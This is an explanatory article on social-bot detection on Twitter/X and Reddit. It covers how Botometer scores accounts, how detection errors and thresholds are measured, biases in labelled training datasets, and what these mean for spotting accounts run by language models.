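# Bot scores, thresholds and evasion: what social-bot research implies for detecting accounts run by language models

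## What a social bot is and how detection errors are measured

A social bot is a social media account that software controls, wholly or in part. Some social bots post weather reports or museum pictures under names that identify them as bots. Others pose as people, with someone else's photograph and a made-up biography. Their operators (the people or organisations that run them) use them to sell things, inflate follower counts, or make a political opinion look more popular than it is. Since about 2010, computer scientists have been building detectors, programs that try to distinguish social bots from accounts that people run by hand. Most of this work has dealt with Twitter, which became X in 2023, because Twitter for years let outsiders collect data about its accounts and Facebook did not. The best-known detector, Botometer, gives an account a bot score, a number that is higher the more the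 account resembles known bots.

The term "social bot" has never had a settled definition. *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2015) describes a social bot as an algorithm that produces content and interacts with people automatically, "trying to emulate and possibly alter their behavior". Taken literally, that excludes bots that imitate nobody, yet the same article lists plain news feeds among the harmless social bots. Later definitions drop the imitation requirement. *Social Bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2023) requires only that algorithms partly control the account, and *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts any account that is totally or partially automated. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) uses a much narrower definition, in which a social bot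 is an automated account whose malicious operator wants to manipulate public opinion.

Whether a detector has made an error depends on the definition of a bot. If a news agency's account publishes headlines through a script, a detector that flags it is right under the broad definition and wrong under the narrow one. Gallwitz and Kreil inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as social bots and reported finding no real ones. Cresci and colleagues object that the pair labelled automatic headline accounts as human, and so counted errors by a definition the detector did not use. That explains some of the disagreement but perhaps not all of it, since flagging an account on which a person types every post is an error under either definition. The broad definition has a practical advantage, because someone with enough access could check whether an account is automated but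 would usually have to guess its operator's intentions.

Many accounts fall between human and bot because they are only partly automated. These are often called cyborgs. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, ask whether the term covers a person who schedules tweets with an ordinary tool such as Tweetdeck, or a broadcaster whose account posts automatically under occasional human supervision. In the 2017 British general election, some voters volunteered their real profiles for political automation. Nobody has set a threshold for how much automation makes a human account a cyborg, or how much human attention makes a bot account one.

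An LLM-driven account is a newer kind of social bot. A large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text, writes its posts. Sometimes the model also chooses when to post and whom to answer, and people often call such software an agent. In 2018, Gorwa and Guilbeault described the typical social bot as a script that posted fixed messages or copied other users and could not hold a conversation. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) contrasts such scripts with bots that use a language model to produce personalised text suited to its context. Montti (2026), in *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*, reports that X spent 24 hours in July posting updates on its campaign against LLM-driven accounts. Arntz (2026), in *Flirty OnlyFans promoters on X may be using AI to appear human*, describes accounts that send personalised replies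 and voice notes, but says only that they may be using AI.

These accounts matter most on open platforms such as Reddit, where anyone can open an account without proving who they are. Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, note Reddit's commitment to anonymity and pseudonymity. According to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), the company asks users to prove they are human only when it already suspects a bot. The company running such a platform can look at internet addresses, sign-in emails and browser fingerprints, but outside researchers can see little beyond an account's public profile and behaviour.

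### Four properties behind one word

Much of the argument about bots arises because people use the word for four different things. *Automated posting* means software publishes without a person triggering each post. *Machine-written text* means a program composed the words. *Concealment* means the account presents itself as something it is not, usually an ordinary member of the public. *Common control* means one operator runs several accounts. Any of these can occur without the others, and the combinations below call for quite different treatment.

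| Account | Automated posting | Machine-written text | Concealment | Common control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person who has a language model polish posts before publishing them | no | yes | no | no |
| A declared bot that posts museum pictures | yes | no | no | no |
| A newsroom account that schedules its headlines | partly | no | no | no |
| Paid workers who type under invented names | no | no | yes | yes |
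| The same workers pasting in text from a language model | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Scripted accounts that pose as voters and repeat one slogan | yes | no | yes | yes |
| A single agent that poses as a person | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A thousand such agents with one operator | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Anyone who looks for bots by testing for machine-written prose can end up flagging real people. Even a perfect test for such prose would flag the account in the top row, which belongs to the person it appears to belong to. Somebody writing in a second language might use a model this way every day.

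Openly automated accounts are common and often welcome. Sun and colleagues assembled 3,389 Reddit bots from two public projects in which users vote on whether a bot's contributions are good or bad. Many of these bots moderate discussions, fetch information or tell jokes. Reddit's own moderation bot, AutoModerator, has posted more than 600 million comments since 2015. The collection also includes openly automated accounts that used GPT-2, an early language model, to imitate the users of particular Reddit communities in forums set up for the purpose. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the sample leans towards harmless bots, because covert ones tend to disappear before they collect the ten votes that the study required.

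Few automated accounts on Twitter identified themselves as automated. Wojcik, Messing and colleagues (2018), in *Bots in the Twittersphere*, searched the profile descriptions of 140,545 accounts for the fragments "bot" and "automat". They found 636 matches, under half of one per cent, and some of those were people. Failing to disclose automation need not be deceptive, however, since a newspaper that never mentions its scheduling software does not mislead anyone about who is speaking.

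False identities that people operate by hand have caused at least as much confusion. Gorwa and Guilbeault reserve the word "sockpuppet" for these. The best-known sockpuppets came from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company near St Petersburg that reportedly housed hundreds of paid writers with fabricated profiles. The press regularly called them "Russian bots", and Polish speakers use "troll" and "bot" almost interchangeably. This loose usage has political consequences, since governments now dismiss dissidents as bots, as Gorwa and Guilbeault point out.

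The table deliberately omits harmful intent. Stieglitz, Brachten and colleagues (2017), in *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?*, reviewed 103 papers and found that 52 of them used the word "malicious" for some bots or their behaviour. They treat intent and imitation of humans as separate dimensions. Their example of a malicious bot that doesn't imitate humans is the crude spam bot, which posts near-identical messages in bulk and is obvious to any reader. Intent matters a great deal to what a platform should do about an account, but it is hard to infer from the account's data, and a score for resemblance to known bots does not measure it.

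### Three questions that detectors have to answer

People put three different questions to detectors, and a tool can do well on one while failing on another.

A moderator needs to know whether an account is a bot before suspending it. A user wondering about a stranger's reply needs to know this too, and every error affects a particular account.

The share of accounts that are bots is a property of a population, so errors about individual accounts can cancel out when estimating it. If a detector misses five bots and wrongly flags five people, its bot count is still exactly right.

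Evidence that accounts belong together comes from similarities between them, such as sharing the same links, using the same wording or posting in the same minute. Yang and colleagues observe that coordinated accounts often look normal when inspected one at a time, and that not all of them are automated. Accounts run by a team of paid typists should therefore be classified as human when judged individually and as a coordinated group when compared with each other, and the two results don't contradict each other.

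After the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, published the 2018 study, several readers tested their own Twitter accounts and scored above its threshold, the score at which an account counts as a bot. Wojcik replied in a Pew question-and-answer piece that the team had set the threshold to get a good average estimate across the population of accounts. Wojcik added that the team might have used another method to judge individual accounts, with more emphasis on avoiding flagging people as bots.

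### Recall, false positive rate, precision and AUC

Suppose that 100 accounts contain 20 bots and 80 humans, and that a detector flags 24 of them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Humans | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

*Recall* is the share of all bots that the detector flags (16 of 20, or 80 per cent). The four bots it misses are false negatives. The *false positive rate* is the share of all humans that the detector flags (8 of 80, or 10 per cent). *Precision* is the share of flagged accounts that are bots (16 of 24, or about 67 per cent).

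The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse, and the mistake is serious. In this table, 10 per cent of humans are flagged, and a third of the flagged accounts are human. The first figure is the false positive rate, which divides the eight wrongly flagged people by all the humans. The second is one minus precision, and it divides the same eight by all the flagged accounts. Somebody about to act on a flag needs precision, which also depends on how many bots there were to find and falls when bots are rare.

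Accuracy, the share of all 100 accounts that the detector classifies correctly, is 88 per cent here. That is only 8 percentage points higher than the 80 per cent a detector would reach if it never flagged any account.

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. If a slightly higher threshold flags 15 of the 20 bots and 5 of the humans, recall drops to 75 per cent and precision rises to 75 per cent. The detector now flags 20 accounts, which happens to be the true number of bots, so its estimate of the bot population is exactly right even though a quarter of the accounts it flags belong to people.

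Because each threshold gives different figures, researchers often report the *AUC* (area under the curve of recall plotted against false positive rate), which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human. The 20 bots and 80 humans make 1,600 pairs. If the bot scores higher in 1,440 of them, the AUC is 1,440/1,600, or 0.90; a tie counts as half. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Yang and colleagues report values of 0.90 to 0.94 for the early versions of Botometer. The AUC measures how well the scores rank the accounts in a given test set. It does not show how many people a chosen threshold will flag, and it does not carry over to accounts unlike those in the test.

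Which error is worse depends on who has to deal with it, and researchers have different concerns from platform operators. Ferrara and colleagues call false positives the worst kind of error for an operator, because a company would rather miss a bot than suspend a real customer.

### Who has relied on bot scores

Election research was among the areas that used bot scores most. Ferrara (2019), in *Bots, elections, and social media*, summarises a study of the 2016 American presidential race that collected 20.7 million tweets from nearly 2.8 million users. Scoring every account would have taken too long, so the team ran the 50,000 most active through Botometer and labelled those scoring above 0.5 as bots. This gave 7,183 likely bots, and another 2,654 accounts were too close to the threshold to classify. Humans retweeted bots at about the same rate as they retweeted other humans, which Ferrara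 took as a sign that the bots were very effective. False positives could also explain the result, since people would be expected to retweet the supposed bots at a similar rate if many of them were in fact enthusiastic humans. The replies are some evidence against this explanation, because humans replied to the supposed bots significantly less often than to each other.

Errors can also bias comparisons between political camps. In *#DebateNight*, Rizoiu, Graham and colleagues (2018) scored users from a set of 1.5 million who tweeted about the first presidential debate of 2016, and concluded that pro-Republican bots had more influence than pro-Democrat ones. They also note that accounts run by teams, such as those of organisations, are often misclassified as bots. If one side had more of these accounts, or more influential ones, part of the measured difference would come from campaign staff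 rather than bots.

In a Pew study of automated linking on Twitter, Wojcik and colleagues took about 1.2 million tweets from the summer of 2017 with links to 2,315 popular websites, and attributed 66 per cent of the links to suspected bots. They had checked Botometer against 100 accounts that their own staff classified by hand, and the most accurate threshold on that sample gave a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.86. But the 66 per cent is a share of links, so accounts that post more links count for more. The 500 most active suspected bots alone posted 22 per cent of the links to popular news sites, and a few mistakes among accounts like these would change the figure more than hundreds elsewhere. News organisations were the most obvious accounts to be mistaken for bots, but when the team removed 1,980 verified accounts that Botometer had flagged, the overall figure stayed at 66 per cent.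 Misclassified verified accounts are therefore an unlikely source of the result, though misclassified active users without a verification badge remain a possible one.

Vosoughi et al. (2018), in *Science*, used bot scores to test whether automated accounts explained why false news spread farther and faster than true news on Twitter. They ran the analysis without the accounts identified as bots by BotOrNot (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016), the detector later renamed Botometer, and then with those accounts put back. False news travelled farther either way. The result held with a second, independent detector and with different thresholds. Bots sped up true and false stories about equally, and the researchers concluded that people were responsible for the difference. One of them, Sinan Aral, told Scientific American that the true impact of bots matters because it affects how society deals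 with false news. The most dangerous error for this argument is a missed bot, which stays in the data as a human. Varying the threshold and changing the detector guard against this error only if at least one of the two detectors could recognise the bots in question.

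## How Botometer computes a bot score and what its training data teach it

Botometer is a supervised classifier, a program that learns to sort accounts from labelled examples, in this case tens of thousands of Twitter accounts labelled "bot" or "human". A bot score therefore measures how closely an account resembles those that the people who assembled the examples called bots. Much of the dispute about the tool is about how they found and labelled the accounts.

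Researchers at Indiana University opened Botometer to the public in May 2014 and kept revising it as bots changed. By 2022 it was handling about a quarter of a million queries a day. Version 4, released in September 2020, was the last full version before Twitter closed off its data. Scores from different versions are usually not comparable, so a score of 0.5 may mean different things in two studies done a few years apart.

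### One account through version 4

According to *Botometer 101*, a tutorial for social scientists (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022), when a user enters an account's name, Botometer uses the account's 200 most recent tweets and other people's tweets that mention it to compute more than 1,000 numbers, or features, in six classes. Profile features include the length of the screen name, the age of the account and whether it still has the default picture. Content and language features include the numbers of nouns, verbs and adjectives in the tweets. The other four classes cover the account's friends, the network of retweets and mentions around it, the timing of its posts, and their sentiment (how positive or negative the wording is).

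The result is a long list of numbers, and every later step uses only that list. A person looking at the same account might notice that its posts contradict each other or that its photograph shows a well-known actor, but such details affect the score only if one of the features captures them.

Botometer classifies the row with a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions that ends in a verdict. For example, one branch might classify an account as a bot if it is less than 60 days old and still has the default picture. A program chooses the questions during training. It searches the labelled accounts for the feature and cut-off that best separate bots from humans, splits the accounts there, and repeats the search within each part. A single tree makes many mistakes, so the program builds many trees from different selections of features.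 The score is the share of trees that classify the account as a bot. If 70 out of 100 trees did so, the score would be 0.7.

Version 4 uses several forests. CNetS's *Botometer V4* (2020), the release notice from the Indiana research centre behind the tool, explains that human accounts behave much alike, while bots come in many types with distinct habits. Accounts sold to inflate follower counts have little in common with accounts that flood a hashtag with advertisements, and a single forest would need questions that suit both. The developers therefore trained a specialised forest for each type of bot and another for humans. Botometer combines their results into one overall score, taking each forest's confidence into account.

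Botometer also shows users a separate score for each of six bot types. "Fake follower" covers purchased followers, "financial" covers bots that post about stocks and cryptocurrencies, and "self-declared" covers bots listed in the online directory botwiki.org. "Spammer" draws on several collections of spam bots. "Astroturf" combines hand-labelled political bots with accounts that systematically delete their posts and join schemes to follow one another in bulk. "Other" covers the rest.

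An overall score near 0.5 often means that some of an account's features resemble a bot's and others a human's. In the tutorial, Yang and colleagues give the example of an operator who produces posts as an ordinary user would but controls many accounts with a script. An LLM-driven account could show a similar mixture, with the model writing the ordinary-looking posts.

Scores also change over time, because new posts push old ones out of the 200-tweet window. An account that posts 16 times a week replaces the whole window in about three months. Yang and colleagues tracked one such account from September 2020 to November 2021 and found that its score kept fluctuating. They advise researchers to compute scores right after collecting tweets. Scores computed six months later may reflect quite different behaviour, and Twitter may have suspended some of the accounts by then.

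### Why 0.7 is not a 70 per cent chance

Early versions of Botometer returned the forest's raw score between 0 and 1. Many users read it as a probability, which is a mistake according to the tutorial. An account that scores 0.7 is more bot-like than one that scores 0.3, but the score does not mean that it has a 70 per cent chance of being a bot, or that it is "70 per cent bot".

Botometer's score reflects how many of its decision trees classify an account as a bot. The probability that an account with a given score is a bot also depends on how common bots are in the population, which doesn't change how the trees classify each account. Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 bots score about 0.7, and so do 10 of every 1,000 humans. In a population of 1,000 bots and 1,000 humans, 50 accounts get that score and 40 of them are bots, or 80 per cent. In a population of 1,000 bots and 9,000 humans, 130 accounts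 get it and 40 are bots, or 31 per cent.

From version 3 onwards, the website displayed scores from 0 to 5 to discourage people from reading them as probabilities. Only the scale changed, so 3.5 out of 5 is equivalent to 0.7 out of 1. The website also began to report the complete automation probability, which combines the score with an assumed base rate.

Botometer's content and sentiment features assume English. For an account that tweets in Turkish, a count of English adjectives is meaningless and may push the score either way. Botometer therefore also computes a language-independent score, using a separate model trained without linguistic features (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019, *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots*). In version 4, the website infers an account's main language from a sample of its tweets and chooses the score accordingly.

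The two scores come from different classifiers, so a researcher cannot mix them in one analysis. In the tutorial's worked example, Yang and colleagues dropped accounts that did not tweet in English. The score that omits English features is still not equally accurate in every language, and the tutorial lists non-English accounts among those on which accuracy may fall.

### BotometerLite and the archive left after 2023

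Collecting 200 tweets and the mentions for every account was slow because Twitter's limits allowed at most 43,200 accounts a day. A study of millions of accounts could take weeks or months. BotometerLite, which the team released alongside version 4, uses only an account's profile, which raised the limit to about 8.6 million accounts a day. Each downloaded tweet also included the author's profile as it stood at the time of download, so BotometerLite can score accounts in old collections of tweets, including accounts that no longer exist.

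In exchange, it ignores what the account posts and how others respond to it. Yang and colleagues say that its more limited training data may make it less accurate on some types of bot, and they recommended version 4 wherever feasible.

Its developers had noticed that some datasets contradict one another, as one would expect when different teams label accounts by different standards. To choose the training data, they therefore trained a classifier on every possible combination of eight candidate datasets and compared the results on three criteria: accuracy on the training accounts, accuracy on datasets held back from training, and agreement with the full Botometer. The best combination used only five of the eight.

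Botometer's present service uses this profile-only model. In 2023, X ended free data access for researchers. The *Annual Report 2022-2023* (2023) of the Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe), the Indiana University centre that maintains Botometer, describes how the centre lost the data feed on which much of its research depended. According to the report, such work on Twitter "is no longer possible".

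In June 2024 the centre released a replacement, Botometer X, which OSoMe's programmer documentation, *Botometer X Python API* (2024), describes as being in archival mode. The original Botometer fetched data and computed a score on request, whereas Botometer X looks up a stored score that BotometerLite computed from data collected before June 2023. Each entry contains a username, an identification number, a score and the time of the calculation. The documentation's example is Botometer's own Twitter account, which scored 0.09 on 27 May 2023.

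Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api*, an undated catalogue entry, also mentions the option of calculating new scores from data that the user provides. This helps someone who already has a collection of tweets, but not someone who wants to check a stranger's account today and cannot get the data from X.

Botometer has outlasted some of its companion tools. OSoMe's *Archived Projects* lists two as unavailable: BotAmp, which compared bot amplification in two sets of tweets, and BotSlayer, which helped users detect coordination. But Botometer's development seems to have slowed. As of July 2025, the latest release of its Python package dated from June 2024, according to piwheels' *botometer*, a page on a site that distributes Python software.

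The archive is of little use for detecting accounts run by language models, because it closed only about six months after ChatGPT's public release. Accounts opened since then have no stored score. An older account that changed hands last year, or whose owner has since connected it to a language model, still has its 2023 score.

### Where the labels come from

Version 4 was trained on 14 datasets, which Yang and colleagues list in the tutorial along with how each was labelled. Their figures add up to 37,575 bots and 26,442 humans.

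| Source of the labels | Bots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Spam bots that posted links to pornographic sites | 17,882 | 0 |
| Accounts promoting stocks, labelled by signs of coordination | 7,102 | 6,174 |
| A 2017 collection, *cresci-2017*, labelled by various methods | 7,049 | 2,764 |
| Seven datasets that people labelled by inspecting accounts | 2,882 | 11,087 |
| Purchased fake followers | 1,087 | 0 |
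| Politicians' accounts and bots | 875 | 499 |
| Bots that identify themselves as bots | 698 | 0 |
| Celebrities | 0 | 5,918 |

Nearly half the bots come from the pornographic spam collection, and the top three rows supply 85 per cent of them. Fewer than 8 per cent come from datasets that people labelled purely by inspection. Covert political bots, the kind that most worried the election researchers, are a very small share of the total. The specialised forests of version 4 reduce the effect of this imbalance, because the spam accounts do not dominate the training of the forest that detects fake followers. However, a forest cannot be trained to recognise a kind of bot that is missing from the collected data.

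More than a fifth of the human examples in Botometer's training data are celebrities. Cresci and colleagues object to Gallwitz and Kreil's tests of Botometer on public figures because social media teams usually manage such accounts, which makes them unrepresentative of ordinary users. The same objection applies to using celebrities as training examples of human behaviour.

Yang and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that none of the training labels rests on independent proof of who or what was running the account. They use the labels as stand-ins for the truth because the datasets include many typical bots and a practical tool needs a starting point. One of the smaller datasets consists of about 500 accounts that users had reported as wrongly classified. After inspection, 380 of them went into the training data as humans and 139 as bots.

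The developers evaluated version 4 by five-fold cross-validation. They split the labelled accounts into five parts and tested the classifier on each part in turn, training it only on the other four. The AUC was 0.99, where 1 would mean that every bot scored higher than every human.

That result is less impressive than it looks, because each round of training normally includes accounts from the same sources as the test accounts. The classifier has already been trained on thousands of pornographic spam bots before it is tested on another. Seven of the 14 datasets contain only bots or only humans, so any quirk in how a team gathered one of them reliably predicts the label. A classifier will use that quirk whether or not it has anything to do with automation. The tutorial likewise limits its claim of high accuracy to accounts in the datasets and accounts elsewhere that resemble them.

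### Simple rules and unfamiliar datasets

Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, tested how much a classifier can learn from the labelled datasets. They examined 11 public datasets, which included many of the accounts used to train Botometer, and found 58 published papers that used at least one of them. On each dataset, they trained a single decision tree that classified each account using at most four tests. They compared its performance with the best published result, which often came from a neural network or a large random forest with hundreds of features.

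The best-known case is *cresci-2017*, whose accounts a neural network had classified almost perfectly. Hays and colleagues reached 98 per cent accuracy by asking only whether an account had used the word "earthquake". The collection's human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which an automated account replied to users who tweeted about earthquakes and asked them for more information. A reply showed that the user was human, but selecting accounts this way also meant that nearly every human in the collection had written "earthquake". A different yes/no question, also used alone, worked just as well.

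Other collections had similar defects. In *twibot-2020*, checking only whether Twitter had verified an account classified accounts with 82 per cent accuracy, 5 percentage points below the best published model. The team that built the collection had started from well-known verified users, followed their connections to find more accounts, and automatically labelled every verified account human. In *caverlee-2011*, two questions were enough for 91 per cent accuracy, and one of them was about when the account was created. The researchers had used decoy accounts to catch spammers over about eight months. Spam accounts tend not to last, so most of the bots were new when they were caught.

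The table gives the simple tree's accuracy on each collection and its distance in percentage points from that of the best published model. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which Hays and colleagues trained a random forest on all but one of the collections and tested it on the one left out. This column gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of humans correctly left unflagged. Random guessing gives 0.50 on this measure, whatever the mix of bots and humans.

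| Collection | Questions, at most | Accuracy of simple tree | Points below best published model | Balanced accuracy when left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| twibot-2020 | 1 | 0.82 | 5 | 0.55 |
| feedback-2019 | 3 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.56 |
| rtbust-2019 | 4 | 0.71 | 22 | 0.53 |
| pan-2019 | 2 | 0.92 | 3 | not tested |
| midterm-2018 | 1 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.77 |
| stock-2018 | 3 | 0.80 | no published figure | 0.56 |
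| cresci-2017 | 1 | 0.98 | 2 | 0.84 |
| gilani-2017 | 3 | 0.77 | 9 | 0.52 |
| cresci-2015 | 3 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.83 |
| yang-2013 | 4 | 0.96 | 3 | 0.62 |
| caverlee-2011 | 2 | 0.91 | 8 | 0.57 |

On seven of the ten collections with a published figure, the simple tree came within 5 points of the best model. The large gap on *rtbust-2019* may be because its creators identified the bots by the suspicious timing of their retweets, and Hays and colleagues did not have the timing data. Accuracy also overstates how well the simple trees perform where one class is much larger. On *yang-2013*, which is about 90 per cent human, the tree missed many bots, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 19 points below the best model's.

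Bots are harder to identify than this suggests, because simple rules that work on one collection do not work on the next, and neither do more complex models. On six of the ten collections left out of training, the forests' balanced accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.57, barely better than guessing. It was between 0.71 and 0.83 on accounts from the collections they had trained on. The forests did best on *midterm-2018* and the two *cresci* collections, where the left-out accounts overlapped with the training data or had been gathered in a similar way.

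The forest also made opposite errors on two of the collections. On *yang-2013* its overall accuracy was 0.32 and its balanced accuracy 0.62. Given the numbers of bots and humans in that collection, those figures imply that it caught nearly all the bots but also flagged about three quarters of the humans. On *gilani-2017* it missed most of the bots. A higher threshold would have flagged fewer humans in *yang-2013* but missed even more bots in *gilani-2017*.

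Hays and colleagues also trained a random forest on each collection separately and tested it on each of the others, using only the numbers of followers, accounts followed, tweets and lists. Most of the results were again no better than guessing, and some were worse. A forest can do worse than guessing when the bots are very active and the humans quiet in the collection it was trained on, and the reverse is true in the collection it is tested on. The pattern was much the same when they used every feature that a pair of collections shared.

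These failures may occur because the collections contain different types of bot, which is the idea behind version 4's specialised forests. Hays and colleagues therefore grouped the bots by type, following Botometer's scheme. Shallow trees distinguished most types from humans fairly well, with 94 per cent accuracy for fake followers and 89 per cent for spammers. But they could also identify which collection a bot of a given type had come from. For spammers from seven collections, balanced accuracy was 0.75, compared with less than 0.15 for guessing. One group of spammers tweeted in Italian, and another had liked several tweets while the rest had liked none. Identifying the collection would have been much harder if each one were a fair sample of a single population of spammers. A forest for spammers may therefore learn to recognise these particular batches, and might not recognise the next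 one.

The experiments by Hays and colleagues show that a detector's very high score on these collections is poor evidence that it will work elsewhere. They do not show how often Botometer is wrong, because the researchers did not run Botometer itself on new accounts, and their forests were weaker than version 4 to begin with. CNetS also reported that version 4 performed better on unseen accounts than version 3 had.

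### The reply from the bot researchers

Cresci and colleagues answered in a paper first posted in 2023 and revised in July 2025. They had a stake in the matter because four of the six had helped assemble *cresci-2017*, and the other two, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, are developers of Botometer.

They argue that peculiar datasets are unavoidable because bots come in botnets, groups of accounts that one operator creates for one purpose. These accounts resemble each other and differ from everyone else's, so a dataset that contains a botnet will contain its peculiarities. On this view, the peculiarities that Hays and colleagues attribute to researchers' carelessness come from the bots themselves.

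This explains some of the findings. The spammers who tweeted in Italian were working for a candidate in Rome's mayoral election, so any representative sample of their tweets would contain a lot of Italian. It does not explain the earthquake question, because the accounts that shared that peculiarity were human. Nor does it explain why verification status was so informative in *twibot-2020*, where the researchers' labelling rule guaranteed that it would be. Hays and colleagues could also tell which of six collections a human account came from, with a balanced accuracy of 0.43, compared with less than 0.17 for guessing. Botnets cannot explain that result either, because the accounts were human.

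Cresci and colleagues also argue that a complete dataset is impossible. It would require a random sample of all the bots on a platform, but operators hide their bots, and nobody knows how many botnets remain undiscovered or what they look like. This seems right, and it suggests that a few more collections would not fix the problem. Hays and colleagues do not expect more collections of the same kind to help much either, but they hope platforms will release richer data with better labels. A platform could at least draw a random sample of its accounts, which would remove the biases that come from starting with celebrities or earthquake victims, but it would still have to decide which of the sampled accounts were bots.

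This argument makes matters worse for anyone using a bot score, because if the undiscovered botnets are unlike the known ones and nobody can sample them, nobody can measure how well a detector finds them. The two sides disagree about who is to blame for the state of the data, but they largely agree about what it means for supervised detectors. Cresci and colleagues write that performance on known accounts is only a proxy for performance in the wild, and that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem".

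Their complaint about scope is stronger, because Hays and colleagues tested only supervised classifiers. Other detectors need no labelled examples and look for groups of accounts that act alike. Many of those were invented because supervised detectors failed on new bots. The earthquake question and the results on left-out collections don't measure how well the group methods work, so they can't support a verdict on the whole field.

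But this does not help Botometer, which is supervised. In the 2022 tutorial, Yang and Menczer had rejected unsupervised methods as the basis for a general-purpose tool because such methods detect only specific behaviours defined in advance. A researcher who wants to know whether accounts act together can switch to a group method, but anyone who wants a score for a single account still has to use the kind of classifier that Hays and colleagues tested.

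Cresci and colleagues also call it unfair to compare a general detector with a trivial rule fitted to one dataset, especially when the rule uses information that the researchers had relied on to select or label the accounts. This objection would be a good one if Hays and colleagues were proposing the earthquake rule as a detector, but they explicitly say they are not. They argue that when one question gets 98 per cent, a neural network's near-perfect result on the same accounts cannot show whether it has learned anything deeper.

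The charge that Hays and colleagues presented known problems as new is partly fair. Researchers had reported since 2013 that supervised detectors struggled with sophisticated bots, and others had already tried leaving datasets out of training. However, Hays and colleagues cite some of that work, including the paper behind Botometer version 4, and say that bot researchers do not consider the problem solved. Their contribution was to trace the failures to particular decisions about which accounts to collect.

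Cresci and colleagues also point to practical successes. Platforms have removed accounts that academic studies identified as malicious bots, and have independently removed others that researchers also found suspicious. This is good evidence that detectors find some real bots, but it reveals little about the bots they miss or the people they wrongly flag, because a platform's removals don't identify either group.

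When Botometer's developers encountered unfamiliar bots, their standard response was to label some and train a new version. CNetS gave this as the main reason for version 4. Cresci and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of Twitter's data has made retraining much harder, because researchers can no longer easily collect new examples. The newest datasets used to train version 4 date from 2020, and the accounts in such datasets are often a few years older than the publication date. Botometer was therefore trained only on bots that were active before ChatGPT existed.

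## Thresholds, base rates and the humans flagged as bots

Botometer gives each account a score, so a researcher counting bots or a moderator removing them has to choose a threshold above which an account is treated as a bot. The share of humans among the flagged accounts depends on that threshold and on the base rate, which is the share of bots among all the accounts examined. If bots are rare, a detector that flags only a small fraction of humans can still flag more humans than bots.

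### How researchers chose their thresholds

The best-supported thresholds come from accounts that people have labelled by hand. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, took 300 accounts from each tenth of the score range and labelled them with the help of four volunteers. They chose the threshold at which the classifier agreed with the labels most often. On their enlarged set of labelled accounts, the classifier flagged 15 per cent of the humans and missed 11 per cent of the bots. Pew Research Center chose 0.43 in a similar way, using its own sample. As a check, it found that Twitter had since suspended the suspected bots at a higher rate than the other accounts. Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018), in *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, used 0.5 because it "maximizes accuracy", and repeated their analysis with other thresholds.

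The most accurate threshold for one sample may be a poor one for another. Accuracy counts every error equally, so a sample with a larger share of humans, and therefore more people to flag wrongly, favours a higher threshold. The best threshold also depends on the type of bot. In Varol and colleagues' data, human scores peaked around 0.1, those of older and simpler bots around 0.9, and those of newer bots around 0.6. A threshold of 0.75 would catch most of the older bots and probably miss most of the newer ones.

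Many researchers took their threshold from earlier work. *Not just conspiracy theories*, a study of accounts that tweeted about vaccines, uses Pew's threshold of 0.43 and counts 17 per cent of 1,754 accounts as likely bots. Pew had fitted that value to accounts that shared links to popular websites. *Social Bots' Involvement in the COVID-19 Vaccine Discussions on Twitter* uses 0.5 and cites previous studies. In the Botometer tutorial, Yang and colleagues call 0.5 the most common choice and cite a study of fake news that used 0.7 and one of vaccine tweets that used 0.8. For the followers of seven German parties, Keller and Klinger (2019) used 0.76 in *Social Bots in Election Campaigns*, a threshold that Gallwitz and Kreil call unusually high.

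Some studies set the threshold on the complete automation probability (CAP) instead of the bot score. *Whose Lives Matter?* (Zhang, Shah and colleagues, 2019), a study of reactions to mass shootings, used a CAP threshold of 0.25, according to *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020). *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres, 2024) used 0.65 for tweets about Extinction Rebellion's climate protests. The researchers wanted few false positives, because humans mistaken for bots would distort their measurement of how bots affect people. They also picked the strictest threshold that did not sharply reduce their sample, although the need for more data is not evidence that an account is a bot.

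### The same tweets at 0.5 and at 0.7

Yang and colleagues show in the tutorial that changing the threshold can reverse a finding. They collected 2,000 tweets for each of three cashtags and compared the share of tweets from likely bots. A cashtag works like a hashtag but uses a dollar sign followed by a stock or cryptocurrency symbol. AAPL is the symbol for Apple, while SHIB and FLOKI are cryptocurrencies. In the table, p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the true shares were equal.

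| Comparison | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| SHIB and AAPL | SHIB higher (p < 0.001) | AAPL higher (p < 0.001) |
| FLOKI and AAPL | FLOKI higher (p < 0.001) | AAPL higher (p < 0.001) |
| SHIB and FLOKI | SHIB higher (p = 0.009) | no significant difference (p = 0.38) |

A researcher using a threshold of 0.5 would report that bots are more active in tweets about the cryptocurrencies than in tweets about Apple, but would report the opposite with a threshold of 0.7.

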